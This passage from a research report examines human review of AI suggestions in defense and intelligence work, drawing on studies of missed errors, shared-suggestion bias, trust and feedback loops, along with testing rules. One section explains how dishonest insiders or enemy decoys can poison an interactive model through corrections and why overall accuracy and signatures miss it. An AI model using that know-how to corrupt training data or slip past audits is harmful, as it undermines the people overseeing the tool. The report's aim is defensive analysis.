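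By a rough estimate from these figures, people missed about 33% of the wrong suggestions and rejected about 33% of the right ones. The estimate assumes that the four wrong suggestions each contained a different kind of error (digits, year, category and rules), and the second rate follows from the overall accuracy of 67%. Most of the rejections of right suggestions would have come from the BlackBerry table. On the other two tables, people would have rejected only about 10% of the right suggestions.

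Some map errors are also easier to spot than others. Anyone can see that an outline is wrong if it cuts across a town, but an outline that follows the low-tide line looks correct to someone who does not know that the map's rules call for the high-tide line. This supports using subject experts as reviewers, though the experiment did not include any experts for comparison.

The bonus had no clear effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small and too hard to win. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start also did not make people noticeably more careful later. A supervisor could not have spotted the mistakes from the time people took, because they spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not.

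### Skeptics and enthusiasts

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those who liked AI missed more errors. Skeptics rejected more correct suggestions but were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. But researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so skepticism may partly reflect something else, such as a habit of reading closely.

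The skeptics' advantage also depends on how often the tool is wrong, and in this experiment it was wrong more often than right. For example, suppose a skeptic misses 20% of errors and rejects 10% of correct suggestions, while an enthusiast misses 40% and rejects 5%. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the skeptic is right 84% of the time and the enthusiast 75%. If only 5% are wrong, the enthusiast does better, at 93% against about 90%. Even then, the skeptic may be the better choice if missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct suggestion.

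The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show whether suggestions made people more or less accurate than working alone. People working alone do miss things. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how well language models can infer facts about speakers from what they say, compared labels that people had produced in large batches with later, more careful ones. For eight of the nine labels, the original labels had a precision above 90%, but recall was often only about 50%. For instance, people overlooked that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" (in Italian) suggests a vegetarian speaker, which a model detected. The comparison concentrated on cases where people and the model disagreed, so recall across the whole collection was probably higher.

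### How reviewers' mistakes enter the training data

When a model trains on reviewed suggestions, it also trains on the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions and 200 are wrong. Reviewers who miss 30% of the wrong ones leave 60 errors, and if they wrongly change 5% of the 800 correct ones, they add 40. Review has halved the error rate, from 20% to 10%, but the model still trains on 100 wrong labels.

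If reviewers keep the same two rates, the benefit shrinks as the tool improves:

| Wrong suggestions per 1,000 | Errors missed | Right suggestions spoiled | Wrong labels after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 40 | 12 | 48 | 60 |

In the last row, review makes the labels worse. Review improves labels only when the tool's error rate is above o / (1 − u + o), where u is the undercorrection rate and o is the overcorrection rate. Here that threshold is 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. Reviewers' rates would probably change as the tool improved, because people tend to reject fewer of a more reliable tool's correct suggestions but miss more of its errors.

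The calculation optimistically assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong suggestion always supplies the right answer. Beck and colleagues scored only whether people recognized an error, so someone who replaced a wrong figure with another wrong one still counted as correct.

The errors that reviewers miss are also likely to resemble one another. If the 200 wrong suggestions were split evenly among the four kinds of error in the emissions experiment, and reviewers caught each kind at the same rate as in that experiment, about half of the missed errors would be rule violations. Similar errors harm training more than the same number of unrelated ones. In a nearest-neighbor model such as GRAIT's, similar pixels with correct labels can outvote a single mislabeled one. But if reviewers always accept the low-tide line, the similar pixels are mislabeled too, and the model will keep suggesting that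 line.

For the same reason, reviewed labels are a poor standard for measuring the tool's accuracy. In the example with 200 wrong suggestions, reviewers accept 820 suggestions, of which 760 are right and 60 are wrong. An evaluator who treated their labels as correct would put the tool's accuracy at 82% instead of 80%. The estimate is close only because the evaluator would count 60 of the tool's errors as successes and 40 of its successes as errors, and these mistakes nearly cancel out.

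### Why agreement between reviewers can overstate quality

Organizations often check labels by giving the same item to several people and measuring how often they agree. This works reasonably well if they work independently. Two people who each misread a table will probably write down different wrong numbers, so their disagreement reveals the problem. If both first see the same wrong number, they can make the same mistake by accepting it.

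In the emissions results, each reviewer missed about 69% of the rule errors. If two reviewers checked 100 such errors independently, both would accept the wrong figure in about 48 cases and both would reject it in about 10, so they would be wrong in most of the cases where they agreed. In practice, both would probably accept the wrong figure more often than this, because a rule that confuses one person is likely to confuse another.

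Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, directly measured the effect of shared suggestions. They had 410 online workers sort quotes from community conversations by theme. Half the quotes came from conversations about health and vaccination in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic, and half from conversations in Boston before its 2021 mayoral election. Five people labeled each quote. Some workers had no help, and others saw labels suggested by a language model.

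For the New York quotes, only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested were chosen by a majority of the unaided workers. That share was 81% to 87% when workers could see the suggestions. Agreement by all five workers rose from 8% to 38% when the software highlighted the suggested labels in advance. Unaided workers applied one theme, making decisions based on data, to four quotes, while workers who saw suggestions applied it to 19.

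Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of labels. GPT-4's answers were the same both times, but its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The assisted workers also felt more confident than the unaided workers. They took at least 66 seconds per quote, compared with 54 for the unaided workers, though they spent part of the extra time rating the suggestions.

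Themes are a matter of judgment, so these results do not prove that the assisted labels were worse. The suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had overlooked, as the model did in *WhoSaidIt*. But an evaluator who saw only the higher agreement and score could not tell whether the labels had improved or merely moved closer to the model's. To find out, the evaluator would need some labels from people who had not yet seen suggestions.

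In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had participants judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. The system's incorrect advice affected their judgments.

### Correcting face boxes

Correcting a tool may change how much people trust it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) tested this with 153 online workers and an imaginary face detector. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped pay for the study.

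Participants looked at 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes drawn around the faces. In 18 photographs, the researchers had put a box around something else or left a face unmarked. One group only judged whether the boxes were right. The other group also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and the researchers told them that the detector would learn from their corrections between rounds. In fact the researchers had set its accuracy in advance. It rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

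Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust the detector more if it improved after their corrections and less if it did not, because earlier research had found that people trust a team leader who considers their input. But the people who corrected boxes trusted the detector less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. The effect on trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The researchers suggest that correcting the errors, which took more work than the click needed for a right answer, made them more memorable.

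However, the groups differed in two ways. The people who redrew boxes also believed that the detector was learning from them, and they may have been disappointed by how little it learned.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three further experiments, in which the tool's accuracy stayed at about 80%. The first, with 107 participants, separated the two explanations. Some people redrew boxes and others only judged them, and in each group some believed that the detector was learning and others did not. This belief had no significant effect on any measure. People who redrew boxes were more inclined to think the detector had got worse. In every group, estimates of the detector's accuracy fell between the first round and the last.

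In the abstract, the researchers go further and write that when a task has an objectively correct answer, giving feedback "lowered both participants' trust in the system and their perception of system accuracy". Only the first of the three experiments used corrections of that kind, and its results for trust and perceived accuracy were not significant, though the result for perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050). They add that the effect occurred whether or not the tool improved, but the new experiments could not test that because the tool's accuracy never changed. The abstract's wording describes the 2020 results much better than the 2026 ones.

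The first experiment was also not an independent test of the earlier result, because two of its four groups consisted of participants from the 2020 study. It does not refute that result either, since a modest effect on trust could easily fail to reach significance with 107 people. The evidence that correcting boxes lowers trust still comes mainly from one study.

### Adjusting keywords

The other two experiments used text. A simple classifier decided whether passages came from a history or a computer science textbook, and listed the five words that had influenced it most. The researchers had tampered with it so that it treated words such as "hardware" as signs of history. One group of participants gave the classifier no feedback, another corrected its answers, and a third also replaced and reordered the five words. As before, the tool did not actually learn from their feedback.

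Giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either text experiment. Participants in all the groups thought the tool was becoming more accurate, though it was not. The first experiment involved 144 online workers, who all saw the passages in the same order. To check whether the order had caused the illusion, Honeycutt and colleagues varied it in the second, with 94 computer science students, and found the same illusion.

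Their explanation is that objective and subjective corrections feel different. A box either contains a face or does not, so redrawing it feels like fixing a faulty machine's mistake. There is no single correct list of the five most relevant words, so changing the list can feel like teaching the tool the user's own judgment.

Two results from the text experiments do not fit this explanation well. People who only corrected the classifier's answers were making objective corrections, because each passage came from one book or the other, but they did not trust the tool significantly less than people who gave no feedback. People who gave no feedback also believed that the tool was improving, so that illusion cannot have come from teaching it.

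Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for subjectivity directly and that the word lists, unlike the face boxes, also served as explanations. People may have trusted the classifier more because they could see what it relied on. A fairer test would assign people at random to objective or subjective corrections in the same task.

### Control and willingness to use a tool

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an imperfect tool if they can adjust its output. Participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a math test. They could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

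In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the fixed model and about 70% chose an adjustable one. The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered, since 71% chose the model when they could change a forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 68% when the limit was 2. People offered an adjustable model also made more accurate forecasts, mainly because more of them used it.

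*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with forecasts of bicycle rentals. Of the participants who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. Charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day made no significant difference, as 63.9% of participants chose the model with the charts and 60.2% without them. This is some evidence against the idea that seeing a tool's reasoning is enough to make people more willing to use it, although participants saw the charts only once, before they began.

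These results are also hard to reconcile with the distinction between objective and subjective corrections. Honeycutt and colleagues count the work of Dietvorst and colleagues among the studies in which people adjusted a system to suit their preferences. But the people in that work were forecasting facts, a student's rank or the number of bicycles rented, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. If objective corrections generally put people off, the adjustable models should not have been so popular.

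A better explanation may be how obvious the errors are. People forecasting test scores cannot tell which of the model's forecasts are wrong, so a small adjustment feels like a contribution, while people correcting face boxes see a model error each time they make a correction. Having a choice may also matter, since the forecasters could leave a forecast alone but the people correcting face boxes had to fix every error they noticed. No experiment has yet compared these explanations directly.

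The studies also took their measurements at different points. In their first two studies, Dietvorst and colleagues recorded whether people chose to use a model they had not yet tried, while Honeycutt and colleagues asked for opinions after people had used one. Someone could insist on control over a tool and then think less of the tool after using that control. But this difference does not fully explain the conflict, because in a third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had been free to modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe the model was better than they were.

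Letting people correct a tool can make them use it more without improving their decisions. In a prediction task with 292 participants, *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that the option to monitor and adjust an algorithm's recommendations raised people's preference for the algorithm by 7 percentage points. But people were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and the accuracy of the decisions fell. Whether control improves the results probably depends on what people would do without it. The forecasters in the other studies gained because many would otherwise have relied on their own, worse guesses.

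None of the participants in these experiments were defense analysts. Nearly all were online workers or students, and most sessions with a reported length lasted less than half an hour. An analyst who knows the subject should catch more of the errors that depend on the subject's rules, but may have to use whatever tool the agency has bought. Over months of use, the analyst's memory of the tool's errors could fade or build up.

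Both lines of research are relevant to GRAIT. Analysts can move any point, which should make them more willing to use the tool, but its mistakes are often obvious and the analyst has to drag each misplaced point into position. Correct points need no action, so nearly all the physical effort goes into fixing errors. If memorable errors do lower trust, analysts could adopt GRAIT willingly and still come to think it less accurate than it is.

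## Keeping a system safe while it learns

Each correction that becomes training data can change the model, so the version analysts use gradually diverges from the one testers approved. A ship detector that found 90 of 100 warships in a March test may find 95 or only 80 by June, after training on 4,000 corrections.

### The tested model and the model in use

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and its partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand advise organizations to test a model again whenever new data or user feedback enters it. The guidance does not specify how often to test a tool that trains after every batch of corrections. Taken literally, it could mean a test every few minutes. An organization can automate the tests, or save up corrections and update the model less often.

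Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which users cannot understand how or why an update changed a system. A doctor may enter the same symptoms for two patients and get different diagnoses because the model changed between the visits. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, since adding training data sometimes lowers accuracy. Copies of one model at two hospitals can also diverge if each learns from local data.

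This opacity matters because people learn from experience when to rely on a tool. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which model updates disrupted what users had learned, and the joint accuracy of users and model dropped sharply until the users relearned when to rely on it. An analyst who knows that a detector confuses tankers with cargo ships will check the tankers. If an update fixes that confusion but introduces one between ferries and landing ships, the analyst will still be checking tankers instead of ferries and landing ships.

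Freezing the model would avoid these problems, but a frozen model can get worse as its training data becomes stale. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) write that this decline can be substantial in clinical models, and that updating them is necessary but has its own risks.

### Context shift

Context shift is a change in place, season, sensor or mission that makes new data unlike the training data. It affects fixed models too. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is very different. Similarly, a program trained to judge sentiment in one dialect of Arabic is a poor guide to social movements across the Middle East.

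The cause can also be invisible. Hatherley describes a diagnostic model that gets worse because a hospital replaced its record-keeping software, even though the patients are the same. An image model could fail in the same way if a satellite operator changed how it processes images.

The usual sign of a shift is a rise in corrections, as at Johnson Lake, but some shifts reduce corrections. If an enemy adopts new camouflage and a detector stops recognizing launchers, the detector raises fewer alarms and analysts have less to correct. A week with few alarms may mean the launchers have left or the model no longer finds them. Analysts can help distinguish the two by regularly searching images for which the detector raised no alarm.

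### Loss of earlier skills

A model can lose an old skill while it learns a new one, because the standard update reduces the error on the current example even if that raises the error on earlier ones. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose a simple detector flags anything above a set temperature in thermal images as a running engine. In the desert, rocks reach 35°C and engines 60°C, so a threshold of 50°C separates them. The team then moves to the Arctic, where rocks are −10°C and engines 30°C, and the team's corrections lower the threshold to 10°C. When the team returns to the desert, the detector flags every rock. A large model can store both rules, but updating it on Arctic data does not by itself preserve the desert rule.

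Analysts working in the Arctic can't see this failure, because the tool keeps improving on their current work. To detect it, someone has to keep the desert test set and retest the model on it after each update. An overall score can also hide the loss. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* criticizes judging updates by aggregate performance alone, because an update meant to improve a model can introduce new errors. For example, a model that goes from 900 right answers in 1,000 to 920 may have fixed 50 errors and made 30 new ones in places where its users had learned to trust it.

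Developers can mix old examples into each round of training, but this makes it harder for the model to adapt. In a test on images from the North Carolina coast, GRAIT's developers got better results when they regularly cleared the model's memory. The images covered only 20 days, so the test could not show what earlier learning the model would have lost by the next winter.

### Errors that return as labels

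A wrong suggestion that an analyst accepts becomes a training label, so the next version of the model is more likely to repeat the error, and with more confidence. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, studied this loop in simulations. They used a simple rule for how labels go wrong:

recorded label = 1 if the true label is 1, or if the model wrongly answers 1 and the user accepts it; otherwise 0

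Adam and colleagues write p for the probability that a wrong answer of this kind becomes the recorded label. In an analyst's tool, p is roughly the undercorrection rate for false alarms. They mostly set p to 1, the worst case, in which nobody corrects anything.

The researchers worked mainly with about 31,000 records of intensive care patients in Boston, and the task was to predict death within 48 hours. They considered a case in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies, so the prediction is then recorded as correct. They trained models on data from 1996 to 1998 and retrained them every year on labels that the models' own false alarms had corrupted.

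The settings that performed best at the start did not perform best over time. The threshold with the highest initial F1 score wrongly flagged 19% of the patients who survived. A stricter threshold, which wrongly flagged only 9% of them, performed better on average after 2002. When the false-alarm rate was 20%, the most complex neural network deteriorated much faster than the simplest model because its greater capacity let it learn the errors more thoroughly. With clean labels, that capacity would have made it the better of the two.

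Adam and colleagues also tried three ways of finding the corrupted labels automatically, but none did better than chance on a set of credit records. Corrupted labels can even make the model appear to improve, because its predictions increasingly match labels that it supplied.

Human review helped in the simulation. A model with a 20% false-alarm rate and half its errors corrected held up better than one with a 10% rate and no corrections. However, the simulated reviewers caught errors at random, while the workers who checked emissions tables tended to miss the same kind of error. Real review may therefore protect a model less than this result suggests.

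Keeping old, clean data slows the loop. Suppose a tool starts with 1,000 correct labels and each update adds 500 more, of which 5% are wrong. After four updates, 3.3% of its 3,000 labels are wrong. If it keeps only the latest 1,000, 5% are wrong. Adam and colleagues found that frequent updates did more damage when the model discarded old data. Clearing the memory, which helped GRAIT adapt to a changing coast, would therefore leave it more exposed to its own mistakes.

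The feedback loop might begin when the tool labels some trucks carrying long irrigation pipes as missile launchers and a busy analyst accepts a few of those labels. After retraining, the tool mislabels more of these trucks and assigns the labels higher confidence scores. The signs would be more reported launchers in farming districts and rising agreement between analyst and tool, without any improvement on a held-out test set.

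*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reports that retraining a model on its past outputs can make it both more useful and more biased, and that the loop stays stable if the outputs are consistently calibrated. Suppose 30% of a group of ambiguous trucks are launchers. A model that always gives the likelier answer will label none of them as launchers, and unless someone corrects those labels, the next version will learn that none are. A model that answers "launcher" 30% of the time would preserve the proportion but frustrate an analyst who needs to know about one particular truck.

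### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately placing harmful examples in the data a model learns from. In an interactive tool, users' corrections change the model, so a dishonest insider or someone using a stolen account may be able to poison it without altering the software. An enemy can also deceive honest analysts, for instance with decoys, and their corrections then train the model on the same errors.

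Harmful data can be hard to recognize one example at a time. Experts often disagree with a tool and with one another, so a single false correction looks like an ordinary judgment or slip. The harm may appear only in the pattern across many corrections. Automatic methods missed accidental errors in the credit data, and an attacker would have a reason to hide deliberate ones.

Overall accuracy is also a poor indicator of poisoning. Suppose poisoned corrections made the launcher detector from the earlier example miss ten more launchers, all of one type. Its accuracy would fall only from 97.9% to 97.8%, though it might no longer find that type at all. Better signs are a drop in recall for one narrow class, or an account whose corrections consistently differ from other analysts' corrections on the same material.

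NSA and its partners recommend keeping an unalterable record of data changes, with each revision digitally signed by the person who made it. If investigators come to distrust an account, they can then find every change made through it. A signature does not show that a correction was right, however, and an attacker with full access to an analyst's account may be able to sign as that analyst. *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), from Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), argues more broadly that human overseers cannot catch problems they cannot see, so systems also need stress tests under realistic conditions.

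### Learning without unsafe steps

Some researchers have tried to prove that a system will stay safe while it learns. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents a method called GoOSE. The learner is an autonomous program that tries things and observes the results, with no analyst to correct it, so "interactive" means something different here than in the work described so far.

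The program makes decisions, such as where a rover should drive next. A decision x is safe if q(x) ≥ 0, where q is a safety margin that nobody knows in advance. The program gets a noisy measurement of q(x) when it tries x, but it must never try an unsafe decision.

GoOSE estimates q with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess μ(x) for every decision and a measure of uncertainty σ(x). The uncertainty is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. From these come a lower and an upper bound:

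l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

The factor β sets how cautious the bounds are. The method also assumes that the margin cannot change by more than L per unit of distance. A measured safe decision z can then vouch for its neighbors:

x is known to be safe if l(z) − L × d(x, z) ≥ 0

x may be safe if u(z) − L × d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0

Here d(x, z) is the distance between the two decisions, and ε is the precision beyond which further measurement isn't worthwhile. Suppose the margin at z lies between 0.6 and 1.0, L is 0.2 per step and ε is 0.1. Anything within three steps of z is known to be safe, because 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Anything up to 4.5 steps away may be safe. The method also rules out safe places that the rover could not safely reach or leave.

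GoOSE wraps around an existing learning algorithm that does not account for safety. That algorithm proposes a decision from those that may be safe. If the decision is known to be safe, GoOSE allows it. If not, GoOSE takes measurements at safe decisions that could show whether it is. Earlier methods explored the whole boundary of the safe region, including parts irrelevant to the task. Suppose the proposal is four steps from z. If new measurements narrow the margin at z to between 0.85 and 0.95, the safe range grows to 4.25 steps and the proposal goes ahead. If they narrow it to between 0.65 and 0.75, even the optimistic range shrinks to 3.25 steps. Unless the proposal is within the optimistic range of another safe decision, GoOSE removes it and the algorithm must propose another.

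Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, every decision the program tries will be safe. The proof requires at least one decision known to be safe at the start, well-behaved noise, and a known limit on how irregular q can be.

The researchers tested GoOSE on artificial functions, on 800 artificial grid maps and in simulated drives over real Martian terrain. The Mars test covered 64 routes at 16 sites. The rover could climb slopes of 30°, but they set the limit at 25° as a precaution. To find a first safe path, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as an earlier method with similar guarantees. A third method, SEO, needed 38% as many and took far more computing time, but its exploration cost was 0.7% of the earlier method's, compared with 12.7% for GoOSE.

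These experiments did not use the settings from the proof. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 3 because the theoretical value made exploration less efficient, and they dropped L because it is hard to estimate. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, criticize such shortcuts in SafeOpt, a closely related family of methods, because replacing the proper bound with a rule of thumb loses the theoretical guarantee. They also argue that engineers currently cannot reliably derive the required limit on irregularity from what they know about a system. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that the program can take unsafe steps if the limit is too low and can get stuck if it is far too high.

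Two papers offer partial repairs. Fiedler and colleagues propose a version whose safety depends only on a known L and bounded noise, which engineers can sometimes get from physics. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the limit from data and proves a safety guarantee for the result.

### Does the method suit intelligence analysis?

The rover can measure a slope as soon as it reaches it, but an analyst who accepts a label gets no such measurement. The harm from a wrong label may come weeks later in another organization, or nobody may ever trace it to the label, so there are no measurements of q to learn from.

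The assumption of gradual change also fails. Neighboring points on a hillside usually have similar slopes, but when two trucks look almost identical from above, one may carry missiles and the other irrigation pipes. A school can stand next to a barracks. An analyst therefore cannot conclude that a target is lawful because a similar one was.

An organization could instead choose something measurable, such as recall on a held-out test set, and require every new version of the model to stay above a minimum. But it can test new versions offline, where a bad one harms nobody, so it doesn't need GoOSE's careful exploration. It can still use GoOSE's approach of treating untested conditions as unsafe. A team could start with regions and sensors where it has checked the tool, and extend its use to others only after checking it there. This policy is sensible but has no mathematical guarantee.

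### One wrong label on its way to a target list

The ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that militaries may use decision-support systems for choices ranging from strategy to whom or what to attack. A label can therefore travel a long way from the screen where an analyst accepted it. In this invented case, the tool has marked a truck full of irrigation pipes as a launcher, with 70% confidence:

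| Stage | What happens to the label | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | A tired analyst accepts it | A closer look, or a warning that the tool has few examples from farmland |
| Database | It becomes a fact, without the 70% | A rule that the confidence and the reviewer's name stay attached |
| Training data | The model learns that such trucks are launchers | A second check before training |
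| Combined picture | It "confirms" a report that came from the same image | A search for the original source of each item |
| Written assessment | "A launcher is present at the farm" | An editor who asks for the evidence |
| Target list | The truck becomes a candidate for attack | A fresh image, examined by someone who has not seen the label |

Later checks help only if they add something new. If four reviewers each caught half of all wrong labels independently, one in 16 would get through. If the last three only read the first reviewer's note, one in two could get through. A wrong label is also harder to correct late, because someone has to find every report that repeated it and remove the error from the training data.

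*Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (Blasch, Sung and colleagues, 2019) proposes applying the standards of Directive 203 to machine output as well as to analysts' reports. Each result would come with its probability, its sources, and information about the training data and how people labeled it. In the truck's case, a reader could have seen that the "launcher" label rested on one image and a model trained mostly on data from elsewhere.

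Organizations can also remove checks under pressure. Probasco and colleagues cite press reports that people supervised the Israeli targeting systems Lavender and Gospel extensively before October 2023. According to the reports, policy then changed, and a source said, "We didn't go through them one by one."

### Finding weak points before deployment

Wrong labels are easier to stop if designers have worked out beforehand where they could go unnoticed. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for finding such weak points. The person analyzing the system draws a diagram of what the people and the machine each do, marks every point where one passes something to the other, and applies a general list of possible failures to each point. That person then adapts the failures to the application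 and traces their causes and effects.

At each handover, one question is whether people will use the output as the designer intended. If the designer meant "launcher" as a prompt to look closer and the targeting staff treat it as an identification, that is misuse. Six more questions concern the machine's output. Here they are applied to the launcher tool:

| Property | Question for the launcher tool |
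|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is it right in farmland, as well as overall? |
| Bias | Do its errors have a pattern, such as long loads? |
| Variability | Does the same image always get the same label? |
| Stability | Does a slight shadow change the label? |
| Uncertainty | Does the stated confidence reach the person who decides? |
| Robustness | Does it get worse gradually or suddenly in unfamiliar terrain? |

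Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary air traffic system that recommends an order for landing aircraft. A controller who cannot understand a recommendation in time may ignore the system from then on, or follow it blindly. Tracing backward from this problem, they find that possible causes are unusual data and a recommended order that keeps changing with small changes in the input. One of their remedies is to watch for operators who accept recommendations in unusual patterns.

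The method requires few resources and would probably have exposed the missing confidence value in the truck example. But the paper describing it does not report testing whether teams that use it find more problems than teams that don't. The method also examines a system at only one moment. When a tool learns, an update can change the answers to all six questions, so someone would have to ask them again.

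### Limits on safe use

Probasco and colleagues ask three things about any decision-support system: whether its scope is clear, whether the data support its conclusions, and how people and the machine work together. A program that calculates what a sniper could see from a given point has a narrow scope, so testers can check it thoroughly. Probasco and colleagues are more worried about language models sold as all-purpose assistants, because users will use them for tasks that nobody has tested.

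Probasco and colleagues are also wary of prediction. Weather forecasters have enormous amounts of data and understand the physics, yet their forecasts are reliable for only about a week. Defense analysts have far less data, because there have been at most a few hundred uprisings and enemies hide their most valuable equipment. Some uncertainty will remain however much data a system has, just as seeing a thousand coin tosses doesn't help predict the next one. Probasco and colleagues would rather have a system report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with certain indicators than report a 90% chance of an uprising. The first wording leaves the analyst to judge whether the present case resembles the past ones.

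Their recommendations are all about people. Commanders should set conditions for using a system and be able to withdraw it when circumstances change. Operators should qualify on it, and units should be certified frequently or even continuously. Each unit should have an AI safety officer and record incidents. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a later policy paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls this person a responsible AI officer and recommends recording users' mistakes as well as the system's flaws.

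Probasco and colleagues wrote about decision-support systems in general. Their first condition is harder to meet when a system learns from corrections. A commander can approve a detector for desert use because testers checked it there. After a winter of corrections from the Arctic, the detector is still approved for the desert, but it may now mistakenly flag rocks there.

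## What defense organizations require

British military rules would require retesting that detector on desert images after users had corrected it over the winter. American rules also require testing, but none of the main ones deals specifically with models that learn from users' corrections.

The binding documents are statutes, presidential orders, and directives that a department's staff must follow. The others are principles, which set aims, or guidance, which gives advice. The difference between a statute and a department's own directive became more important in January 2026, when the US Defense Department gave a board the power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

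### The Defense Department's principles and strategy

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, according to Lopez's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). Under these principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. People should "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, which gives the example of software that scans aerial imagery for targets. The principles also call for auditable methods, testing throughout a system's life and a way to switch off a system that misbehaves. They set no minimum test and do not require a person to check each suggestion a system makes.

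On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, a name the Defense Department has also used since September 2025. The strategy sets a goal of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive non-statutory requirements, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". The strategy binds the department, but it does not require anyone to review AI output.

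The strategy also omits the 2020 principles. It does not explicitly rescind the department's long-stated preference for meaningful human control, so commanders may interpret that preference differently or ignore it (Defense One, 2026). The department has not withdrawn the principles, and Congress has given them some legal force by requiring the department to create an assessment framework for AI models that includes compliance with them (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

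The strategy encourages learning from users, in a loose sense. It calls for "gathering feedback within days not years" and for sending out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. It has no provision for checking whether the feedback is right.

### Testing rules

In December 2024, the department issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual is not a statute, so the board could probably waive its requirements, except for tests that a law also requires.

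The board cannot waive the annual defense act that became law in December 2025. Section 1533 of the act creates a team to set performance standards and testing procedures for AI models. The team has until 2028 to assess the major systems and must disband by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Section 1512 requires a security policy that covers all the department's AI and addresses data poisoning. This requirement is the closest the act comes to protecting a tool from harmful corrections, though it concerns deliberate attacks rather than honest mistakes.

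More testing rules are due under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. It gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The methods may never become public, because the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate".

### The intelligence agencies' directive

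The main binding rule for US intelligence agencies is ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505. Staff must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace an AI finding, and they remain accountable for the analysis. Each agency must test its AI continuously or at regular intervals for unexpected changes in performance, audit it periodically, and enter each model in a registry. Agencies must also train their staff in AI. They must tell recipients of data when AI produced or substantially influenced it, unless secrecy prevents this. Where relevant, AI must let analysts meet the analytic standards of Directive 203.

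Congress also requires each agency head to track and evaluate how well the agency's AI performs, including its efficacy, safety and trustworthiness (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602*, 2025).

Directive 505 requires agencies to tell users how to give feedback on a tool's performance, and to respond when the tool performs worse than expected. It has no rule about using that feedback as training data, but two other provisions could affect a tool that learns from corrections.

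The directive requires an agency to give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change to its AI that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. If several agencies share a model that trains on corrections every day, such a change could build up gradually without anyone planning it. The directive also requires notice of unexpected changes as soon as practicable, which depends on someone detecting them.

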